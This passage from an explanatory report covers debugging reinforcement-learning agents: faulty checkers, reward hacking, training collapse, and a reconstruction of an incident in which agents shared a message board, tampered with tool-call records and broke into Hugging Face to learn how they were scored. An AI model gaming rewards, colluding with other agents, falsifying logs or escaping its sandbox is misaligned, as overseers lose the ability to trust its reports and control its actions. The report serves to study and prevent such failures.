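| After fine-tuning on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | 31 |
| One-third of the way through reinforcement learning | 36 |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 62 |
| End of training | 80 |

The difference between 31 and 36 could be chance, but the later increases are too large for that. The developer should therefore look at what the model was rewarded for in the last two-thirds of training. If the first figure had already been 80, the demonstrations or pretraining would be more likely sources of the mistake. Using saved inputs keeps the comparison fair, because a later checkpoint might otherwise write different searches and get different results.

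OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as some of their reinforcement learning progressed. A customer of a hosted model can compare only the released versions. These may differ in data, rewards and size at once, so comparing them gives little evidence of what caused a change in behaviour.

### How a faulty checker teaches a habit

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times. The training program converts the reward Rᵢ of attempt i into an advantage:

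Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then makes the tokens in each attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If three of eight attempts earn 1 and five earn 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are about +1.29 for the three attempts and −0.77 for the five.

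Now suppose the checker for the refund task tests only that the agent paid some refund:

| Attempts | Reward and advantage with the faulty checker | Reward and advantage with a correct checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 refunds $120 | 1, +1.29 | 1, +2.65 |
| 2 refund $240 | 1, +1.29 | 0, −0.38 |
| 5 pay nothing | 0, −0.77 | 0, −0.38 |

With the faulty checker, training reinforces each overpayment as strongly as the correct refund, and there are twice as many overpayments. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces opening the old policy at step 3.

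If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. This can make a habit hard to remove. Suppose that by the time the developer repairs the checker, the agent pays the right amount in only 2% of attempts. About 85% of groups (0.98⁸) will then contain no correct refund, so all eight attempts will score 0. Going back to an earlier checkpoint may work better than continuing to train the current one.

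Checkers with this kind of gap are fairly common in public training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 training runs behind an open coding agent by executing each fix alongside the reference fix. In 19.4% of the runs, the two fixes gave different results on a case described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and judged that 6.9% of all the runs had produced wrong fixes that passed the tests. Reviews by other models gave figures as high as 10.5%.

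A reward can also go wrong when it leaves out some attempts. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because training discouraged ordinary failures but not invalid calls. Counting invalid calls as failures fixed this. Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

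Developers can also correct rewards while training continues. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a program that sets the reward of a confirmed exploit to 0 before computing the group's advantages. For the refund task, this would change the overpayments' advantage from +1.29 to −0.38. The paper reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of runs throughout training, though this figure can't include exploits nobody recognised.

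### What to record during training

The average reward would rise under the faulty refund checker, so it can't reveal the problem. Other measurements may:

| Measurement | What a change may suggest |
|---|---|
| Each component of the reward, separately | If one component rises while results on an independent test don't, the model may be exploiting it |
| Spread of rewards within a group | Near zero, the task is too easy or too hard, or the attempts have become alike |
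| Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are | A steady fall is normal; a sudden rise or erratic changes may mean that training is breaking down |
| Response length | Shrinking responses may be efficient or formulaic; growing ones may contain loops or padding |
| Tool errors | A tool has broken, or failed calls help the model avoid a penalty |
| Gradient norm, the size of the change that a batch calls for | Spikes suggest unstable updates |
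| Mismatch between the software that generates runs and the software that trains on them | The updates no longer fit the policy that acted |

The mismatch in the last row arises because developers usually generate runs with one program, built for speed, and compute the updates with another. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The developer should log the difference for every sampled token,

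δ = log π(token | h) in training − log π(token | h) in generation.

A small average difference between the generating and training programs can hide large gaps on a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports small average differences but gaps of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse. The generating program gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the training program gave it as little as 0.01. On the rest of the sequence, the two typically differed by about 0.001. The developers therefore filtered out tokens with large gaps.

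A mismatch can have several causes, and each needs its own repair. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rounding, misreported sampling probabilities, text that becomes different tokens when converted back, and runs generated with outdated parameters. The part due to rounding stays roughly constant, while the part due to outdated parameters grows with the size of the updates. *Beyond Precision* (2026) found that the mismatch changes during training and that reducing the size of the updates on a schedule kept it at a safe level. A mismatch is more likely to explain a general breakdown than a specific habit, since there is no obvious reason why rounding errors would favour the older policy.

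Identifying a specific habit requires looking at the training runs, and Transluce mentions that some people use Docent for this. Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) trained teams of agents in 147 environments, each a set of tasks with its tools and checker. Every one to three days, the researchers searched between 10,000 and 100,000 runs for suspicious commands, lost runs and unusual scores. These searches led to 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments.

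One useful sign was many runs with exactly the same score. In a task to build a WebAssembly interpreter, 53 of 225 runs ended with the score an interpreter gets by printing "error" for every input, which was 75% of the best honest score. A developer can catch such scoring faults before training by checking that trivial strategies, such as always giving the same answer, score about zero.

Zarov and colleagues also warn about false zeros, which occur when an environment fails but reports a score of 0. The training program treats these scores as failures by the agent. If the refund checker tended to time out on long runs, for example, the agent could learn to skip comparing policies because that step makes runs longer.

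### The Echo Trap and template collapse

Training can produce repetitive behaviour even when the checker is correct. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a gambling game (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a walk across slippery ice (Frozen Lake). The model's reasoning was varied at first, but later it repeated fixed phrases, and performance often collapsed. They call this pattern the Echo Trap.

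| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses at about the same time | Step 110 |

On Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards gave 50 steps' warning, where a step is one round of generating runs and updating the model. On Sokoban it gave none. By the time the gradient spiked, recovery was unlikely. The spread also falls when an agent learns to solve every task, so a fall can be a good sign. On Bandit, the average reward was still rising when the spread reached its lowest point.

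Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most between attempts. On Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the runs delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. A larger model on a simulated web shop improved without collapsing, so these step numbers can't be used to predict when another agent would fail.

A follow-up found a failure that entropy doesn't reveal. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the task. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

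H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

The conditional entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning Z varies among attempts at the same task X. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much information the reasoning contains about which task it belongs to. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls.

To estimate the mutual information, the program computes the probability the model assigns to each attempt's reasoning after every task prompt in the batch. It then counts how often the reasoning's own prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning unrelated to the task would match its own prompt 1.6% of the time. For the shop, a low score would mean that the reasoning about the headphones would fit a task about a broken lamp just as well.

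This measure fell before the success rate did. Across training runs with different settings, a version of it had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. That makes it the better warning, though the correlation is only moderate. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight settings the paper examined, including one with its remedy, so shorter reasoning alone is weak evidence of a problem.

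According to the researchers, when all attempts in a group score nearly alike, the reward contributes almost nothing to the update. GRPO and similar methods usually include other terms, such as one that keeps the model close to its starting point. These still push equally hard on every task and gradually erase the differences in how the model responds to them. The researchers tested this by sorting the tasks by how much their rewards varied and training a separate model on each quarter. Both success and mutual information fell steadily from the most varied quarter to the least. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers controlled which tasks each model trained on.

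Training a 3-billion-parameter model on the tasks with the most varied rewards raised its best success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6% to 74.5%. This helped less when the environment was very random, because rewards then vary by luck.

### Two habits that developers traced

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a harmless habit to a single reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, although these made up only 2.5% of all responses. Mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

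OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion whether or not the prompt asked for that personality, so the habit had apparently spread beyond the situations where the model earned the reward. Some of the model's outputs had also become training examples for later fine-tuning, which probably strengthened the habit.

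OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the company added an instruction not to mention them to the prompt of its coding product. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this only removed the prompt that triggered the habit. The post includes no figure for a model trained without the reward from the start, so the diagnosis is convincing but unconfirmed.

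According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed in February that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during reinforcement learning, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from other tasks that did mention one. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that predated both habits. Anthropic doesn't report how often the habits occurred afterwards.

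Problems with training environments continued, and by spring Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. It paused all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings, which left faulty environments in use longer.

### Confirming the diagnosis

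A reward can favour a habit without having caused it. The habit may have come from other data or from something else that changed during training. Going back to an earlier checkpoint can't show whether the reward was responsible, because it removes everything the model learned since then, whatever the cause.

A developer could test what caused the refund habit by training two copies of the model from a checkpoint saved before the habit appeared, on the same tasks and for the same length of time. One copy would use the old checker and the other the corrected one. If the first copy starts overpaying and the second doesn't, the old checker caused the habit. The developer should repeat this with different random seeds, since two training runs can differ by chance. A shorter run or a smaller model would take less compute, but the same habit might not appear.

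Anthropic ran a related experiment by training a model on 80 real environments with exploitable rewards. In simulations, the trained model would break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward to a greater degree than before this training. This is good evidence that such training can cause serious misbehaviour. Training another copy for equally long on repaired versions of the environments would show how much of the change came from the exploitable rewards and how much from additional training.

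After a repair, the developer also has to check for new ways to exploit the reward. Zarov and colleagues found that agents were copying correct fixes from the history of the code they were supposed to repair. When the researchers removed that history, agents in one audit downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 runs. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which need a new scoring rule, from environments that leave a way around the task, which need tighter limits. In the GitHub case, the scoring rule could stay the same, but the agents' network access needed tighter limits.

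Developers can't always find the source of a habit. In an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic tried to find out why Claude Mythos 5 had explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Similar reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on, and the company found no single cause. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced such reasoning in a separate test, which supports using them but doesn't show that a lack of them caused the problem.

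## What debugging evidence can support in a decision to deploy

Suppose the shop's engineers have found that the refund agent opens whichever policy comes first, and have changed the system to prevent it. A manager now has to decide whether to let the agent handle returns again. The engineers might tell her that they understand the failure, that the fix works, or that the agent is reliable enough for the job. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

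### Three claims and the evidence for them

Engineers can fix a failure without understanding it. If the refund tool calculates the amount from the delivery date, the agent can't apply the old policy's amount, no matter why it opened page 112. Knowing the cause doesn't guarantee a fix, because an agent that tends to use the first result may keep doing so after an engineer tells it to compare dates. Even if this fault is completely fixed, the agent may still make other errors, such as sending parcels to the wrong address.

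Managers often rely on further claims about what will happen after a failure, and these need evidence of their own.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| We understand this failure | A complete record; a change to the suspected cause that alters the failure rate more than a control does; correct predictions for new cases | A judge's diagnosis, or the agent's own explanation |
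| This fix works | Failure rates before and after, on the same saved situations; regression tests; no new errors in cases the agent used to get right | One successful rerun |
| The agent is reliable enough for this use | Fresh runs that resemble real use, with an upper bound on the failure rate below a limit set in advance | A high score on the tasks used for debugging |
| The agent can't do X | A limit in the tool or its permissions, which testers have tried to get around | A proof about a surrogate tree; no cases of X in testing |
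| We will notice failures in time | Planted failures at a realistic rate, with the time from failure to shutdown | A monitor that flags a past incident in hindsight |
| We can undo the damage | A rehearsal with the real tools, and a list of actions that nobody can reverse | A saved copy of the previous agent |

Huo and colleagues recommend setting acceptance criteria before deployment and basing them on many runs instead of the output of one. Setting the limit before measuring matters because a team that has spent weeks on a repair will be tempted to accept whatever rate it finds.

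### What 300 clean runs show

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the others, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 late returns would produce 100 overpayments of $120, or $12,000, so 300 clean runs can't rule out a loss that large. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the shop would then need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to get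 back to 1%.

The 300 runs also have to be independent. If the engineers run 30 different orders ten times each, they learn a lot about those orders but much less about others. If the agent always fails on certain kinds of order, the test has only 30 chances to find one, and the bound is close to 10%. Runs used to develop the fix shouldn't count, because the engineers kept changing the agent until those runs passed.

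Even a perfectly independent sample describes only the situations it came from. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of cases where the search returns two conflicting policies and in 0.1% of all others. If 5% of the test cases contain such a conflict, the overall failure rate in testing is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%,

and a test of 300 runs would come out clean about one time in six. Then the shop publishes a new policy and leaves the old one online, so that 40% of live cases contain a conflict. The failure rate rises to about 4%, although neither the agent nor its behaviour in any given situation has changed.

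Developers need to know which situations their tests cover, but Huo and colleagues say there is no widely accepted standard for measuring this. Developers of ordinary software can at least measure what share of the code their tests execute. With agents, practitioners choose edge cases from experience, sample transcripts and set a tolerable failure rate for each project. In open-source agent projects, only about 7% to 8% of tests cover security, performance, privacy and similar requirements. Developers can record the features that caused past failures, such as conflicting documents, and compare how often they occur in testing and in live use.

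### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a specified software vulnerability. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both from August, describe how investigators tried to explain the break-in from the records. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

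About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had improvised a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR had a copy of the board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack. The investigators could trace only three of these, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it found with a simple search for runs that mentioned the board's location. In a new sample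 of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely author.

A shop could run the same check by picking refunds at random from its payment database and looking for the transcript of each one. If any have no transcript, the log is incomplete.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing because container resets had erased some of it and some transcripts ended early.

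Agents had also tampered with tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, so that the transcript showed a different command or result from the real one. The cases METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs, but in either case the recorder should run where the agent can't access it.

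Three people could not read this much text, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. In each of twelve sweeps, the model searched the whole set for one kind of behaviour, such as evading security checks or considering whether to alert a human. It rated each example from 1 to 5, and the investigators read a selection. This was fast but unreliable. One analysing agent overlooked much of the data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to take the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

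### What the investigators concluded about motive

METR had the model label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scores the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
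| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60% of cases, the main aim seemed to be learning about the scorer, and in about 30% it seemed to be finding solutions. OpenAI's report emphasises the solutions more and describes the agents as looking for answers online. Both accounts describe reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. But they suggest different fixes, because blocking access to the answers would do little to stop agents from trying to learn how the scoring works.

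The reports agree that impossible tasks played a part. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

The evidence about motive is weaker than it looks from the numbers. It comes from the agents' reasoning text, which can omit what drove a decision, and from one model's labels, which the investigators had no time to inspect closely. They also couldn't replay the decisions, because OpenAI had blocked access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. With access, they could have restored an agent to the point where it joined, told it truthfully how the test was scored, and counted how often it still took part.

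OpenAI set the dates covered by METR's outside investigation, agreed with METR on its seven questions, and could redact non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. OpenAI did look into training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the environment had become more common during training runs that contributed to the main model, and that both had sometimes earned a reward. Training is therefore a likely source of the behaviour, but a comparison model trained without those rewards would provide a much stronger test.

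OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and scaffold it uses for customers. This is useful evidence that the test conditions made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is less informative because the system was tested on the incident it was expanded to prevent. A manager would also want to know how well the system detects failures its designers haven't seen, and how many false alarms it raises, since most alarms are false when failures are rare.

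### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

The person who approves a deployment will usually read an explanation of a failure rather than the transcripts. Experiments with simpler AI systems suggest that reading explanations can make people more trusting without improving their judgement.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

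Showing people how a model works can even make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

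Explanations that are easy to check can help people avoid following an AI's wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they followed wrong advice depended on the effort that the task and the explanation required. People have a reason to check an explanation if checking it takes much less work than solving the maze.

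None of these experiments used an agent's transcript, where checking an explanation may take hours. The study of 29 people in the search-and-rescue game comes closer, and its participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. In the refund case, "the agent opened page 112 although page 340 was in its results" is a better explanation for a manager than a paragraph about the agent's priorities, because she can confirm it from two lines of the log. A company could also test its reviewers by adding a few deliberately wrong diagnoses to the reports they receive and counting how many they catch.

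### What EU law requires developers to log

The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that approves loans could count as high-risk, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

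Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

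These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028.

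Article 12 states what the logs are for but mostly doesn't specify what they must contain. It doesn't mention a model's exact input, its tool definitions or a copy of the environment, so a company might comply with logs that nobody could use to replay a run. Traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and it is unclear how much detail that requires for an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for an interpretation of the law under which recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

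The logging articles also don't require anyone to explain why the system made a decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions that significantly affect them, but that explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell an applicant that an agent assessed her income and recommended a refusal, even if the bank didn't know what in the model's training or input produced that recommendation.

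### Deploying with monitoring, or understanding first

Supporters of deploying with safeguards argue that good evidence of results can justify using something nobody fully understands. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) makes this case for medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and a careful trial can be a better guide than a plausible theory of the mechanism. Huo and colleagues want organisations to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval beforehand, which need a review afterwards and which the agent may take alone. Automatic alerts, regular reading of sampled transcripts and a rehearsed rollback procedure limit the damage from failures that testing missed.

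Others object that monitoring finds only what somebody thought to look for, and that results from past cases don't show what a system will do in new ones. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. She recommends using models that people can read instead. The Decoder reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's countermeasures address the cause.

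The damage a fault does before monitoring detects it depends on the share of runs that people check. Suppose the shop handles 400 late returns a day and someone reads 50 of the transcripts, or one in eight. If the agent overpays in 3% of cases, the reader has a 95% chance of seeing an overpayment within two days, by which time about 24 have occurred. If it overpays in 0.1% of cases, reaching the same chance takes 60 days, but the number of overpayments by then is again about 24. In general, about 3/f failures occur before the chance of detection reaches 95%, where f is the share of runs that people check. This assumes that the reader recognises every failure.

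The shop may well accept losing $2,880 to twenty-four overpayments, but it wouldn't accept the deletion of twenty-four customer databases. Checking afterwards isn't enough when an action can't be reversed, so the shop needs a limit that applies before the action, such as a tool that refuses the wrong amount.

Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. According to OpenAI, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using an improvised message board, but the advice at the time was that the run didn't have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert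 is false. A rule like this makes a monitor more useful because teams pause the activity by default when they are unsure.

The incident also weakens the case for relying on limits alone, since the agents got past several. A limit in a refund tool protects well against an agent that misreads a policy, but less well against a capable agent that is looking for a way around it. With the second kind of agent, a developer needs to know what it is trying to achieve and whether training encouraged that.

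For most such agents, current methods can't provide that knowledge. Requiring it before deployment would in practice mean not using the agents for those tasks, or leaving the critical decision to rules that people can read. This requirement seems too strict for the refund agent, whose mistakes cost little and whose payments a simple rule can cap. It seems reasonable for an agent with access to systems where one undetected failure would do serious and permanent harm, because no realistic number of test runs without a failure could show that such failures are rare enough.
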